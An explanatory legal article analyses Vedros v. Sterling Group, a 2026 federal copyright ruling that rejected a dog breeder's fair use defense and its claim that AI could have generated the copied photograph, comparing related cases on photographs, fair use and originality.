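# Vedros v. Endless Mt. Labradors: the copyright defense that AI could have made the photograph

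## What happened in the case, and what did the court decide?

*Vedros v. The Sterling Group of the Twin Tiers, Inc.* is a copyright case in the federal trial court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania. Nick Vedros, a commercial photographer, sued a company that breeds and sells Labrador puppies for putting one of his photographs on its blog without permission. On May 14, 2026, Chief Judge Matthew W. Brann ruled for Vedros. The case drew attention mainly because of one of the arguments he rejected, that the company should not be liable because generative AI (software that produces pictures from a written description) could have generated a similar image.

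The official caption names the defendant, a breeder, as The Sterling Group of the Twin Tiers, Inc. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Blogger's Photo Republication Isn't Fair Use*, lists the case under Endless Mt. Labradors, after the company's website, emlabradors.com. Goldman quotes the opinion at the greatest length, and *This is not the defense you're looking for*, a note by the law firm Reed Smith, reproduces a footnote on the AI argument. The account below relies on the passages these two sources quote, not on the full opinion.

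### The photograph and the blog post

Vedros is known for humorous advertising pictures of animals, and he made this one on commission to advertise a dog food meant to help dogs lose weight. It shows a dog with its front paws on a scale and a cat nearby, both looking at the dog's weight. The dog's collar lies beside the scale, and the joke is presumably that the dog took it off to weigh a little less. Vedros had to stage the scene, and Goldman points out that this required a dog and a cat willing to cooperate at the same moment.

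The photograph first appeared in 2007. Its registration with the US Copyright Office dates from April 22, 2014.

On February 4, 2016, Donna Stanley published a post on the breeder's blog titled "A Breeder's Note on Canine Obesity". Vedros's photograph ran above the text as a header, whole and unaltered, with no credit to him. The post described the problems obesity causes in dogs and recommended natural dog food, which the breeder sold on another tab of the same website.

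Vedros's lawsuit has a 2024 docket number, 4:24-CV-02183, and a single claim, copyright infringement. At some point during the litigation, the breeder took the picture down, and a different photograph of an overweight dog has since replaced it. The post had drawn 43 views by the time the picture was removed. That number has little bearing on whether the breeder infringed, but it considerably affects how much the case is worth.

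The defendant was a corporation that sold puppies, and its blog was part of its business website. Brann counted that against it when considering fair use. Goldman's headline and the headline of a report on the photography news site PetaPixel, *‘AI Could Have Made It,’ Blogger Claims After Photographer Sues*, both call the defendant a blogger, which suggests a hobbyist.

The lawsuit came eight years after the post, although the Copyright Act gives an owner only three years to sue once a claim accrues. Many federal courts start counting when the owner discovers the copying, or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. According to Law360's *Image Search Technology Raises New Copyright Questions*, search tools that can find decade-old pictures are now testing the limits of this discovery rule, partly because a defendant may no longer have the records that would prove permission. Goldman,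 in *Blogger Defeats Photographer’s Copyright Claim*, a post on a later case, complains that each new view of an old page nominally counts as a new infringement, so the time limit has more or less ceased to exist online. Neither he nor Reed Smith mentions a limitations defense in Vedros's case. PetaPixel writes that the breeder raised several defenses, but names only fair use and the AI argument.

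### What Vedros had to prove

Copyright gives the author of an original work the exclusive right to copy it, display it publicly, distribute it and adapt it. To be original in the legal sense, which is looser than the everyday one, a work must be created without copying from someone else and with at least a little creativity. Copyright protects the particular expression of an idea but not the idea itself, so Vedros could not have stopped others from taking their own photographs of a fat dog on a scale.

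The line between idea and expression can be hard to draw in a photograph, since the camera records things that no one owns. Tushnet (2013), reporting on an appeal over a news photograph by Donald Harney, describes the usual approach, in which a photographer cannot own reality but can show originality in the lighting, timing, positioning, angle and focus, and also in creating the subject matter. Vedros's picture is among the easier ones to protect because he created his subject, including the collar, while a news photographer has to find most of his subject already there.

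A plaintiff who claims infringement must prove that he owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original elements of the work, as the Supreme Court stated in *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991).

Vedros had no trouble with the second element, copying of the photograph's original parts, because the breeder had taken the whole image. The breeder had no license to argue about, and Reed Smith reports that it did not deny infringement. Photographers' cases can be harder when the defendant has imitated a picture instead of reproducing it. In *Mannion v. Coors Brewing Company*, Kaplan (2005) considered a beer advertisement that almost certainly imitated a portrait of a basketball star, and the main question was how much of what the advertisers had taken the law protected. Cases can also be hard when the defendant had some form of permission. In *Krist v. Scholastic,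 Inc.*, in a neighboring Pennsylvania court, Rufe (2019) dealt with a publisher that had obtained access to a photographer's pictures but was still sued over them.

An advertiser commissioned the picture. Under the Copyright Act of 1976, which governs works made since 1978, a photographer who is not an employee keeps the copyright in a commissioned picture unless he signs it away, or unless the picture falls into one of a few listed categories and both sides agree in writing to treat it as "made for hire". Neither Goldman nor Reed Smith reports any claim that Vedros had done either. Under the older Copyright Act of 1909, the commission could have defeated his claim to ownership. Under the test described in *Stern v. Lavender*, another dispute over photographs, a work from that period belongs to the hiring party if that party induced its creation and had the right to direct and supervise how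 the author carried it out.

The date of registration also affects its value as evidence. Copyright begins when the photographer fixes the picture on film or in a file. Registration is a later, official record of the claim, which the owner of an American work needs before he can sue. Under section 410(c) of the Copyright Act, if the owner registers before publication or within five years after it, the certificate is prima facie evidence that the copyright is valid and that the facts stated on the certificate are true. A court will then accept both unless the other side produces evidence against them. If the owner registers later, the judge decides how much weight to give the certificate.

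Vedros's copyright certificate came more than six years after the photograph, so it did not create an automatic presumption that his copyright was valid. But a judge may still give a late certificate full weight, and an owner can also prove authorship through his own testimony or the paperwork of the commission. The lack of a presumption matters most when the defendant contests ownership, which this defendant apparently did not do. Goldman and Reed Smith do not report what weight Brann gave the certificate, but he could not have granted judgment on infringement without accepting that Vedros owned a valid copyright.

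### The defense, and a decision without a trial

The breeder did not deny infringement, so its case depended on an affirmative defense. Such a defense excuses the defendant's conduct even if everything the plaintiff has to prove is true, but the defendant must prove that the defense applies. The breeder claimed fair use under section 107 of the Copyright Act, which allows some copying without permission after a court weighs at least four factors.

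The first fair use factor is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning that it has a further purpose or a different character from the original's. The second is the nature of the copied work, since courts excuse copying from factual works more readily than from creative ones. The third is how much of the work the defendant took and how important that part was. The fourth is the effect that the use, if it became widespread, would have on the market for the work or on its value. Reed Smith places the argument that AI could have made the photograph under this factor, as a reason to think that the photograph had no meaningful commercial value left to harm.

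Vedros and the breeder both asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. In a case about an allegedly defective snow thrower, the same court, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania, wrote that juries resolve factual disputes but judges decide whether there are any. The plaintiff in that case had only one witness on what caused his injuries, an expert. The court excluded the expert's opinion on that point, which left the plaintiff with nothing to put before a jury.

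Under Rule 56(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the side asking for summary judgment must show that there is "no genuine dispute as to any material fact" and that the law entitles it to win. A fact is material if it might affect the outcome, and a dispute is genuine if a reasonable jury could find for the other side. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada applied these definitions in a suit over water on a shop floor. It refused summary judgment on the negligence claim because the parties disagreed about where the water had come from and how long it had been there.

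In Vedros's case, the photograph, the post, the date and the view count were all on record, and the parties disagreed only about what followed from them in law. Fair use is well suited to a decision on undisputed facts, even though its test has four open-ended factors. A jury may have to settle the underlying facts, but the Supreme Court held in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) that whether those facts amount to fair use is a legal question for judges.

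Both sides asked for summary judgment, but Brann did not have to grant it to either. In the beer advertisement case, Kaplan also had motions from both sides, and he concluded that a reasonable jury could go either way on whether the two pictures were too similar. Brann saw no need for a jury and granted Vedros's motion. Mealey's *Judge Rejects Fair Use Defense From Breeder That Copied Dog Photo* (2026), a legal news notice from four days later, also reports the ruling. Vedros won on both infringement and fair use, with Brann finding the breeder's use commercial and in no way transformative. Brann dismissed the AI argument with little discussion.

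On May 14, Brann decided liability, which is whether the breeder broke the law and must answer for it. Goldman writes that he left remedies for later, meaning how much the breeder must pay, if it must pay much at all. PetaPixel mistakenly says that "liability" will be determined later. Its writer seems to have meant remedies, since the article next predicts that significant damages are unlikely.

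### How much weight the ruling carries

Brann sits on a district court, the lowest of the three main levels of the federal judiciary. Above his court is the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, and above that the Supreme Court. Higher courts' rulings bind the courts below them. A district judge's decision settles the case between its parties, but no other judge has to follow it. In a footnote to *Camreta v. Greene* (2011), reproduced by the legal research service Alexi, the Supreme Court observed that such a decision does not bind even the same judge in a different case.

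The decision has persuasive authority, which means other courts may adopt its reasoning if they find it sound but don't have to follow it. This is common for judicial opinions. Schafer (2018), in *Federal Law, Federal Courts, and Binding and Persuasive Authority*, notes that in most circuits even an appeals court's ruling is merely persuasive if the court leaves it unpublished.

About a month later, a federal district court in California reached the opposite result on broadly similar facts. In *Sokolskyfilm v. Lauren Messiah*, decided on June 16, 2026, it held that a fashion blogger's use of a 1962 photograph was fair use. She had found the photograph through an image search and used it, whole and unaltered, to illustrate a 2009 post on what an army wife might wear to meet her returning husband. Goldman, who wrote about both cases, is not sure how to reconcile them, though he thinks the long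 delay before the suit made the California photographer's claim less sympathetic. ILN IP Insider's *SokolskyFilm, Fair Use, and Why Context Might Soon Be Everything In Copyright* (2026), a lawyer's commentary, finds that the California ruling departs from conventional fair use analysis, because courts have usually been cautious about treating new text around an unchanged photograph as transformative. If that is right, Brann's decision is the more conventional of the two. Neither court has to follow the other, and a third court could follow either.

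Reed Smith's note reports finding no earlier ruling that rejected the AI argument, so a lawyer who meets it in another court is likely to cite Brann's ruling first, whether or not it is binding there. A Third Circuit decision would carry more weight because it would bind the federal trial courts of Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. But an appeal ordinarily has to wait for a final judgment, and Brann's May ruling was not one because remedies were still undecided.

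## Why did the fair use defense fail?

None of the four fair use factors helped the breeder, and its purpose in using the photograph hurt it most. On market effect, Brann accepted that the breeder had done Vedros very little harm but still found that the factor favored Vedros. Judges weigh the factors together rather than counting how many favor each side. The breeder had to supply the arguments and evidence for its defense, and on some points it supplied neither.

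### The purpose of the use

The breeder argued that it had used the picture as part of an educational article, not to sell anything. Section 107 lists teaching among the purposes that can make copying fair, but Brann answered that only the text was educational. The post never discussed the photograph, so he called it "merely an attention-getting thumbnail".

He also found that the use was not transformative. Vedros had made the picture to draw attention to a dog food for overweight dogs, and the breeder used it to draw attention to an article about overweight dogs that recommended a kind of dog food the breeder sold. The picture served the same purpose in the advice column as it had in the advertisement.

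The Supreme Court explained why this matters in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, retells the facts in *Romanova v. Amilus Inc.* (2025), its ruling on another photograph. In 1984 the magazine Vanity Fair obtained a license to use Lynn Goldsmith's portrait of the singer Prince once, as a reference for an artist. The artist, Andy Warhol, made sixteen images from it. When Prince died in 2016, the magazine's parent company paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to put a different one of the sixteen on a cover, without a license from Goldsmith.

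Warhol removed the neck and torso from the photograph, straightened the head, took out the middle grays and colored the image orange. Seven justices held that the foundation's use was still not transformative, because its purpose was the same as Goldsmith's, to illustrate a magazine about Prince with a portrait of him. The two dissenting justices thought Warhol had turned a picture of a vulnerable young man into a picture of an icon, but the majority held that a new meaning or message was not enough. When the copy and the original have highly similar purposes, the copier needs an independent justification for copying.

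Parody is the standard example of a justification for copying, since a parodist has to imitate a work to mock it. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the Supreme Court contrasted parody with copying done only "to get attention or to avoid the drudgery in working up something fresh". The breeder's copying was close to the latter. The Warhol Foundation lost even though Warhol had reworked the portrait heavily, so the breeder, which had changed nothing, was in a weak position.

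PetaPixel attributes the finding to the breeder's display of the whole, unaltered picture. That was part of Brann's reasoning, but a copier does not always have to alter a work to transform its use. Five weeks before the Vedros ruling, the Third Circuit, the appeals court above Brann's, sided with a company that had copied ten works in full, in *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc.* (2026). The plaintiff, ASTM, is a nonprofit that writes technical standards for industry and earns about 70% of its revenue by selling them. The ten disputed standards cover steel and aluminum used in construction. A model building code refers to them, and Philadelphia and other places have adopted that code as law, so builders there must comply with standards whose text does not appear in the public code. UpCodes, a for-profit startup, posted the standards on a website where anyone with a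 free account could read them, and charged only for extra tools.

ASTM asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have made UpCodes take the standards down while the lawsuit continued. The trial judge refused and the Third Circuit agreed, because UpCodes was likely to win on fair use. ASTM publishes its standards to tell engineers what current best practice is, while UpCodes published only the versions that lawmakers had adopted, to tell people what the law is. ASTM had since updated nine of the ten standards, so the old versions of those nine were out of date as engineering advice but still in force as law. UpCodes also had a strong justification for copying, since it could not publish the law without publishing these texts.

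The breeder had no comparable need for Vedros's photograph. Many other pictures of an overweight dog would have suited the post, and the breeder later replaced Vedros's with one. I think this difference best explains the two outcomes, since both defendants were businesses and both copied whole works without changing them.

In September 2026, four months after the Vedros decision, the Third Circuit rejected a fair use defense in a case where the two sides' products had similar purposes. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc.* (2026), a startup had trained an AI search engine for lawyers on thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters's editors write. The startup meant its product to compete with Thomson Reuters's own, and some law firms switched. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called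 the result a disservice to the doctrine. The ruling supports Brann only in part, because the breeder's picture served the same purpose as Vedros's but the breeder was not selling photographs in competition with him.

### Was the post commercial?

Much of Brann's evidence that the use was commercial came from elsewhere on the website. He pointed to the tab selling dog food, tabs linking to homeopathic treatments for dogs, and the site's main business of selling Labradors. He added that the words "A Breeder's Note" in the title drew attention to the author's trade.

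Goldman objects to this part of the ruling. He sees no reason why a post by a knowledgeable seller can't be both educational and commercial, and he thought courts had given up this kind of "link-counting" more than fifteen years ago.

The UpCodes decision gives Goldman some support. The Third Circuit wrote that the inquiry concerns the specific use, that a company's for-profit status is relevant but not decisive, and that indirect commercial benefit carries less weight than direct profit. UpCodes probably gained some paying customers by offering the standards for free, yet the court concluded that commerciality did little to help either side. The breeder charged no one to see Vedros's photograph, and neither Goldman nor PetaPixel reports any evidence that the post sold dog food. If the only commercial connection had been the puppies and the homeopathic remedies, Goldman's complaint would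 be hard to answer, since almost anything a company publishes on its own website would count as commercial.

The dog food is a stronger connection because the post recommended the kind of product the breeder sold. Brann's finding also fits a test from *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), in which the Supreme Court asked whether the user stood to profit from the copyrighted material "without paying the customary price". The breeder's blog often used stock photos, according to PetaPixel, and businesses commonly pay for those.

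Even if Goldman is right, the breeder would probably still have lost on the purpose factor, because a finding that the post was mostly educational would not have given the breeder a reason to use this photograph.

### The nature of the photograph and the amount taken

Brann treated Vedros's photograph as creative under the second factor because it showed a humorous scene and was not "a factual or scientific depiction of an obese dog". A veterinary photograph showing how to recognize obesity would have made the case closer. It might also have helped the breeder on the purpose of the use, since the post could have used it to teach. In UpCodes, the second factor strongly favored the copier because technical standards are factual and these had also become law.

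This factor rarely decides a case by itself. ILN IP Insider reports that the California court in *Sokolskyfilm*, the fashion blogger's case, quoted an earlier ruling to that effect and gave the factor little weight.

Copying a whole work usually counts against fair use, but courts ask whether the amount was reasonable for the purpose. Brann noted that the breeder had offered no argument for why it needed the entire photograph. UpCodes, by contrast, could justify the amount it took. One standard it copied, for steel pipe piles, limits how far a pipe's wall thickness may fall below the nominal figure, but builders find the minimum thickness in a table in the officially "non-mandatory" appendix. The Third Circuit therefore accepted that UpCodes had reason to copy even the supplementary parts.

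Brann seems to have had that passage in mind. He wrote that the breeder had not used the photograph as "explanatory" or "background" material to "aid in understanding and interpreting" anything, phrases that also appear in the UpCodes opinion. The breeder could have argued that a photograph is hard to use in part, and that cropping out the cat or the scale would have ruined the joke, but this would have helped only if the breeder had a good reason to use the joke at all.

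### Harm to the market

The facts helped the breeder most on market effect. Brann found actual harm minimal because the breeder had not offered the photograph for resale, had posted it only on its own website, and had a tiny audience.

But under *Campbell*, a court must also consider the effect of "unrestricted and widespread conduct of the sort engaged in by the defendant". Brann reasoned that if a large share of Vedros's customers began copying his work without paying, Vedros would have much less incentive to make more. He therefore counted the factor in Vedros's favor.

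This rule exists because unlicensed copying often does damage in small amounts. Suppose a photographer sells a thousand licenses a year at $50 each. A customer who copies a picture without paying costs him only $50, which looks trivial in a lawsuit. If all thousand do it, he loses $50,000 and perhaps his business. A court that considered only the harm each defendant caused individually would excuse all of them.

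The test's weakness is that almost any copying looks harmful if a judge imagines everyone doing it. Courts limit it by asking what kind of harm would follow. In UpCodes, the Third Circuit counted only substitution, meaning sales the owner loses because people use the copy instead of the original. For a photograph, that includes the license fees people would otherwise have paid. Vedros's evidence of lost fees may have been thin, since Goldman indicates that Vedros may not have had a standard licensing program for the picture. But Vedros made his living from businesses that wanted funny animal pictures to attract customers, and the breeder was that kind of business. Widespread copying by such businesses could plausibly leave him with less work.

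The Supreme Court also warned in *Campbell* that a defendant will have difficulty proving fair use without favorable evidence about the relevant markets. UpCodes had some evidence that its copying did little harm. Sales of the individual standards had fallen significantly once ASTM updated them, which suggested that few people would pay for the old versions, and ASTM had not shown how many subscribers had canceled. The public also benefited from free access to the law. Even so, the Third Circuit called the factor equivocal. The breeder pointed to its low view count and claimed that AI had already left the photograph without a market, a claim Brann rejected.

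Courts may also infer market harm when a defendant merely duplicates an entire work for a commercial purpose. The Third Circuit refused to infer harm against UpCodes because its use was transformative. Because the breeder's use was not transformative, the inference was easier to draw if the post was commercial. Goldman's objection therefore has some bearing on this factor too.

### Two other websites that borrowed photographs

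UpCodes needed the particular works it copied, while most websites that use a photograph only want an image to go with their text. *Romanova* and *Sokolskyfilm* both involved websites that used photographs this way, but the courts reached opposite results.

Jana Romanova, a professional photographer, took a picture of a Russian woman at home with two snakes and licensed it to National Geographic for a single use. Amilus, a company, copied it and nine other photographs into an article about pet pictures on its website, which readers paid about $5 a month to access. Romanova sued, and Amilus never responded, but the trial judge raised fair use on its behalf and dismissed the case. The judge reasoned that Romanova's picture showed people who kept snakes as pets, while the article had a different message, that pet photography was growing online.

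The Second Circuit reversed in May 2025. Judge Pierre Leval wrote that the copying itself has to communicate something new, and that Amilus had only stated a fact next to the picture. He pointed out that the trial judge's reasoning would let a website sell copies of other people's new novels just by announcing a trend in novels about young love at college.

Leval also found no justification for the copying. He listed examples that courts had accepted, including Google's scanning of millions of books so that people could search them. In another example, a newspaper printed a photograph that a beauty queen had lost her title over, and readers needed to see it to judge whether she deserved to lose the title. Amilus's readers had no such need to see the woman with the snakes.

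The breeder's case was weaker than Amilus's because Amilus wrote about the pictures it copied, but stronger in that the breeder did not charge for access. *Romanova* does not bind a Pennsylvania court, and no one argued Amilus's side of the appeal. Judge Richard Sullivan agreed that Romanova should win, but only because the trial judge should not have raised the defense for an absent defendant. He considered the long discussion of fair use unnecessary.

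Other judges have nevertheless reached similar results. Debevoise's *Copyright's Big Year* (2026), a law firm's review, describes a New York case about an Instagram account that reposted eleven photographs of hip-hop and R&B artists. The court rejected the argument that hashtags such as #throwback had put the pictures in a new historical context. Using an unaltered photograph can still be fair use when the new purpose is different enough. In March 2026 a federal judge in Virginia ruled for a conservative news site that had used a campaign portrait of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to criticize her. The photographer had made the portrait to promote her, according to Bloomberg Law's *Free Beacon Ducks Copyright Suit Over Use of AOC Portrait Photo* (2026).

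*Sokolskyfilm* is harder to reconcile with these cases. Lauren Messiah's post did not discuss the 1962 photograph, but the California court still found the use transformative because the photograph was part of a broader work offering fashion guidance. The court also held that the photograph, though reproduced in full, was "insubstantial in context" because the text around it was "completely independent of the Photo". On market effect, it distinguished the owner's fine-art market, where licenses cost up to $5,000, from a fashion-advice blog.

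Some facts differ from those in Vedros's case. The court found no evidence that Messiah's blog or the post had earned any money, whereas the breeder's post recommended a product that the breeder sold. A fashion blog is also further from the fine-art market than a dog breeder's website is from the market for dog food advertising. A judge could rely on these differences to rule for Messiah and against the breeder.

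Both differences are less clear than they look. ILN IP Insider notes that Messiah's courses, coaching and books brought in millions of dollars over her career, so a judge who looked beyond the post, as Brann did, might well have called her use commercial. Part of the photograph had also appeared in a 1963 magazine advertisement for women's fashion, a subject fairly close to advice about clothes. The owner also had a licensing program for the picture, which should have made market harm easier to show than it was for Vedros.

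The reasoning in the two rulings is harder to reconcile than the results. Neither post discussed its photograph. Brann took this as a sign that the breeder didn't need the picture, while the California court took it as a reason to find fair use. As ILN IP Insider observes, the California approach could oddly give a critic who wrote at length about the photograph a weaker defense than a blogger who ignored it, even though section 107 names criticism and comment as favored purposes. Brann's approach fits better with *Warhol* and the Third Circuit's reasoning in *UpCodes*, since the judges in both cases asked what reason the defendant had for copying.

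Goldman suspects that the California court wanted to dispose of the case, either because so little was at stake or because the post was so old and the statute of limitations did not bar the claim. That might explain the lenient reasoning, but it does not fully distinguish the two cases, since Vedros also sued over an old post that hardly anyone had read.

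## Why does it not matter that AI could have made the photograph?

The breeder argued that someone could have used AI to produce a picture like Vedros's. It did not claim that Vedros had used AI, and he could hardly have done so for a photograph published in 2007. PetaPixel reports that Brann noted the difference because a photographer's own use of AI can affect the copyright in the resulting image.

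Reed Smith treats the AI argument as a point about the photograph's market value. In the passage Goldman quotes, Brann read it more broadly, as a request to rule that "copyright does not protect works which could have been generated with AI". Under that rule, Vedros would have no copyright in the photograph, and the breeder would not need fair use or any other defense. Brann answered that the breeder had no legal support for the rule and that adopting it "would destroy the foundations of copyright law". The breeder had cited *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, but Brann found no support in that case, which concerned a picture with no human author.

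### The reduction to absurdity in footnote 125

Brann gave most of his reasoning in a footnote. He wrote that the breeder could also have photographed one of its own dogs on a scale and, depending on its talent, could perhaps have sculpted Michelangelo's David or repainted the Mona Lisa. By the breeder's logic, copyright would protect only works "which no machine or human could recreate".

This is a reduction to absurdity, which assumes the opponent's claim and derives a result that nobody can accept. Its steps are roughly these:

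1. Assume that copyright does not protect a work that AI could have generated.
2. The reason must be that people who want such a work could get one without copying it.
3. People with enough skill could also get one without copying by using a camera, a brush or a chisel.
4. So copyright does not protect a work that any machine or human could recreate.
5. Some machine or human could recreate almost any work.
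6. So copyright protects almost nothing.
7. Copyright plainly protects a great deal, so the assumption in step 1 is false.

Brann did not state step 2, and the argument is invalid without it, because a rule about AI implies nothing about sculptors. With step 2 the argument is valid, but the breeder could have rejected that step by saying that AI is special because it is cheap and requires no talent. Goldman, who does not defend the breeder, calls generating such an image "trivially easy" compared with staging it. A rule limited to works that anyone could generate in a minute would not extend to everything a gifted sculptor could carve.

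That narrower rule, limited to AI, avoids Brann's examples, including Michelangelo, but still leads to his conclusion in step 6. Image generators can now produce a competent picture of almost any scene a person can describe, and other models do much the same for prose, music and software. The rule would therefore end protection for a large share of what copyright covers, and that share would grow as models improved.

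His examples also differ in whether they involve copying. A breeder who photographs its own dog on a scale uses Vedros's idea, which anyone may do. A painter who repaints the Mona Lisa has to look at it, so she is copying, but lawfully, because the painting is far too old for copyright. The breeder had spoken only of a "similar" photograph, so the example of its own dogs is the better answer. People could photograph their own fat dogs long before AI existed, and no court concluded that photographers therefore had no copyright in their pictures.

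Some critics of copyright would be happy to see most of it go, so a reduction to absurdity won't persuade them. But a district judge can't decide the case on their view, because Congress and the Supreme Court have already settled what makes a work protectable.

### What makes a photograph original

The leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). Feist published telephone directories covering large areas, and for one of them it wanted listings from eleven telephone companies in Kansas. Only Rural refused to sell its listings, and Feist used them anyway. Of the 46,878 entries in Feist's directory, 1,309 matched Rural's exactly. Four of those entries were for people Rural had invented to catch copiers.

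Feist won even though it had clearly copied. The Court held that originality requires only "some minimal degree" of creativity, but that an alphabetical list of everyone with a telephone does not have that much.

Rural had argued that Feist's employees should have gone door to door or telephoned people to collect the information themselves. The breeder also argued that it could have avoided copying, but as a reason for the copier to win rather than lose. The Court decided the case based on what Rural had contributed to its listings, and Feist's other ways of getting them had no bearing on that.

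The Court also rejected the older "sweat of the brow" theory, under which hard work could earn a copyright. This weakens the narrower version of the AI argument, which is that AI could have made the photograph cheaply. Vedros's copyright never depended on how much trouble he took with the dog and the cat, so showing that the trouble is no longer necessary doesn't help the breeder.

An example in *Feist* weakens the AI argument even more. Two poets who have never heard of each other write identical poems. Neither poem is new, but both are original, so each poet gets a copyright. If an identical work that exists does not defeat a copyright, a similar picture that nobody has generated cannot either.

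The Court derived the originality requirement from the Constitution, which allows Congress to protect the writings of authors. Congress could demand more than the constitutional minimum, but it has not. Szynol (2025), in *Copyright and the Myth of Creativity*, recounts that the drafters of the 1976 Copyright Act left out the word "creative" because they feared courts would take it as a reason to raise the standard. A judge who denied protection to everything AI could generate would greatly raise that standard.

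The basic case on copyright in photographs is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1884 decision in *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony*. Napoleon Sarony had photographed Oscar Wilde in his New York studio, and Burrow-Giles had printed about 85,000 copies for sale. The company argued that a photograph had no author because a machine merely recorded whatever was in front of it.

The Court defined an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin" and found that this picture owed its origin to Sarony because he had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, set the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted. The justices did not decide whether an "ordinary" photograph, made without such choices, would qualify for copyright.

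The lithographers had a better argument than the breeder, since they could point to a machine that had helped make the picture. They lost because Sarony had made the choices that gave the picture its form. Vedros made the same kind of choices when he arranged two animals, a scale and a collar.

### Why the breeder's alternatives did not excuse it

Copyright law excuses people who arrive at a similar work on their own. Under this doctrine, called independent creation, neither of the two poets could successfully sue the other. Szynol quotes a 1933 appeals court opinion that two identical works may both have copyright if each is an "independent production".

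The independent creation defense depends on how the defendant actually made or obtained the work. A student who copies a neighbor's exam answer has cheated, even if he could have worked it out himself. The breeder copied Vedros's photograph and posted it, so it could not claim independent creation. By arguing that AI could have made the photograph, the breeder was in effect claiming the defense because it could have qualified for it.

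The breeder did not deny copying the photograph. If a defendant did deny copying, a court might treat the ease of generating pictures as evidence, finding the denial more believable when a common tool produces similar images on request.

The breeder's reasoning would fit patent law better, where what other people could have done does count. Under section 103 of the US Patent Act, an inventor cannot get a valid patent on something that would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. An invention must also be new. In *Burrow-Giles*, the Supreme Court noted that an inventor had to prove novelty to the Patent Office before receiving a patent, while an author needed only to deposit two copies and a title page, and would have to prove originality if he later sued.

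Patents are harder to get than copyrights partly because they are more powerful. A patent owner can stop even someone who came up with the same invention independently, so a patent on an obvious idea would take from the public something that others would soon have found anyway. A copyright owner can stop only people who copied. A copyright in an easily matched picture therefore restricts other people fairly little, because they can still match it independently.

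Kaiser, Song and Frankel (2025) give a similar explanation in *Reconciling Copyright Originality for Photography and Generative Artificial Intelligence*: copyright is easier to get than other intellectual property because it covers only the way a creator has expressed an idea. If courts adopted the breeder's rule, authors would have to meet something like the standard for patents without getting a patent owner's stronger rights.

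### A tool that arrived after the photograph

The breeder's argument would have failed even under patent law. Patent examiners and courts judge obviousness by what skilled people knew before the inventor applied, so a tool invented later does not make an old patent invalid. Vedros published his photograph in 2007, and image generators that could produce such a scene from a written description became widely available only around 2022.

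The Copyright Act has no rule that ends a copyright when technology becomes able to produce the work. An individual author's copyright in a work made since 1978 normally lasts until seventy years after the author's death. Under the breeder's rule, it could end the day a software company released a model capable of making the picture. Nobody could know in advance when that would happen, and a photographer could suddenly have no copyright left to license.

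The breeder's claim that it "could have" made the photograph with AI was also false when it copied the picture. It posted the photograph in February 2016, when it could not have generated anything comparable with AI. The breeder might reply that the photograph stayed online until the lawsuit, by which time the claim had become true. That would excuse at most the later part of the display, and it would reward infringers for leaving copied pictures up until the technology improved.

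The rule would also be partly circular. Image generators can produce humorous pictures of animals because developers trained them on huge collections of existing pictures. Goldman notes that Vedros's photograph may have been used to train ChatGPT. Under the rule, photographers would lose their copyrights because developers had trained a model on their work, without a court considering whether that training was lawful.

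### Do courts protect too many photographs?

Kaiser and colleagues make a more serious argument, somewhat like the breeder's, that courts find creativity in photographs that have hardly any. They begin with *Burrow-Giles*, in which the justices at least took seriously the possibility that some photographs have no author, and describe how later judges came to protect nearly all photographs.

Kaiser and colleagues give the example of a dentist's before-and-after pictures of a patient's teeth, which took five minutes to make. A trial judge found no creativity in them, but an appeals court reversed in 2019, crediting the dentist with choosing a camera, moving in close, having the patient look at the lens and photographing her smiling. Kaiser and colleagues ask whether he should also have received credit for leaving the lights on.

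Another is *Cruz v. Cox Media Group, LLC*, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York decided in 2020. Alex Cruz, who worked for a furniture company, was walking in Manhattan in October 2017 when he noticed a commotion and used his iPhone to photograph the police arresting a man on the ground. He learned only later, from a friend, that the man was the suspect in a terrorist attack. CNN and NBC paid for licenses, but Cox, a media company, put the picture on an Atlanta television station's website without asking.

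Cox argued that Cruz "did not make a single creative choice". Judge Nicholas Garaufis disagreed, holding that Cruz's choice of when to take the picture was creative enough. He distinguished an earlier case in which a court had denied copyright protection to menu photographs of common Chinese dishes. Those photographs only showed customers what the food contained, and a copyright in them might have let one company control the printing of such menus. Cruz, by contrast, had recorded a newsworthy event that would not happen again.

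Cox's argument was much better than the breeder's because it concerned what the photographer had done. Kaiser and colleagues think courts should take such arguments more seriously. Under their proposed test, a choice counts toward originality only if it foreseeably produces an expressive element of the picture. A photographer who crouches in one spot for days waiting for a fish to jump would pass, because the picture results from her waiting, but someone who happens to press the button at a lucky moment would not. Kaiser and colleagues also propose that plaintiffs set out their creative choices at the start of a lawsuit.

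Kaiser and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary sequel to *Burrow-Giles*. Sarony sits down in the armchair where he had posed Wilde, and Wilde walks over to the camera and takes a picture without thinking. Sarony had arranged the room, the light and the camera, yet under current law Wilde would almost certainly own the copyright. They compare Wilde to a person who types a prompt into an image generator. They take their stricter standard from the US Copyright Office, which has refused to protect AI-generated images when users had too little control over the result.

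Their test would be hard to apply to quick photographs. Cruz did not know whom he was photographing, but he could foresee that a picture taken at that moment would show an arrest. Whether his photograph counts as a fast decision or good luck may depend on how well he describes it two years later. The test might also deny protection to some of the news pictures that people most want to see and broadcasters will pay for.

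Szynol argues more broadly that courts do not really look for creativity at all and instead protect any content that a person generated independently. He describes a dispute over the Netflix series *Tiger King* in which a trial court found enough originality in footage from a camera that someone had left running on a tripod. He also points out that ordinary definitions of creativity nearly always include novelty, which copyright law does not allow courts to require. If they could require it, a machine's ability to produce similar pictures on request might begin to matter.

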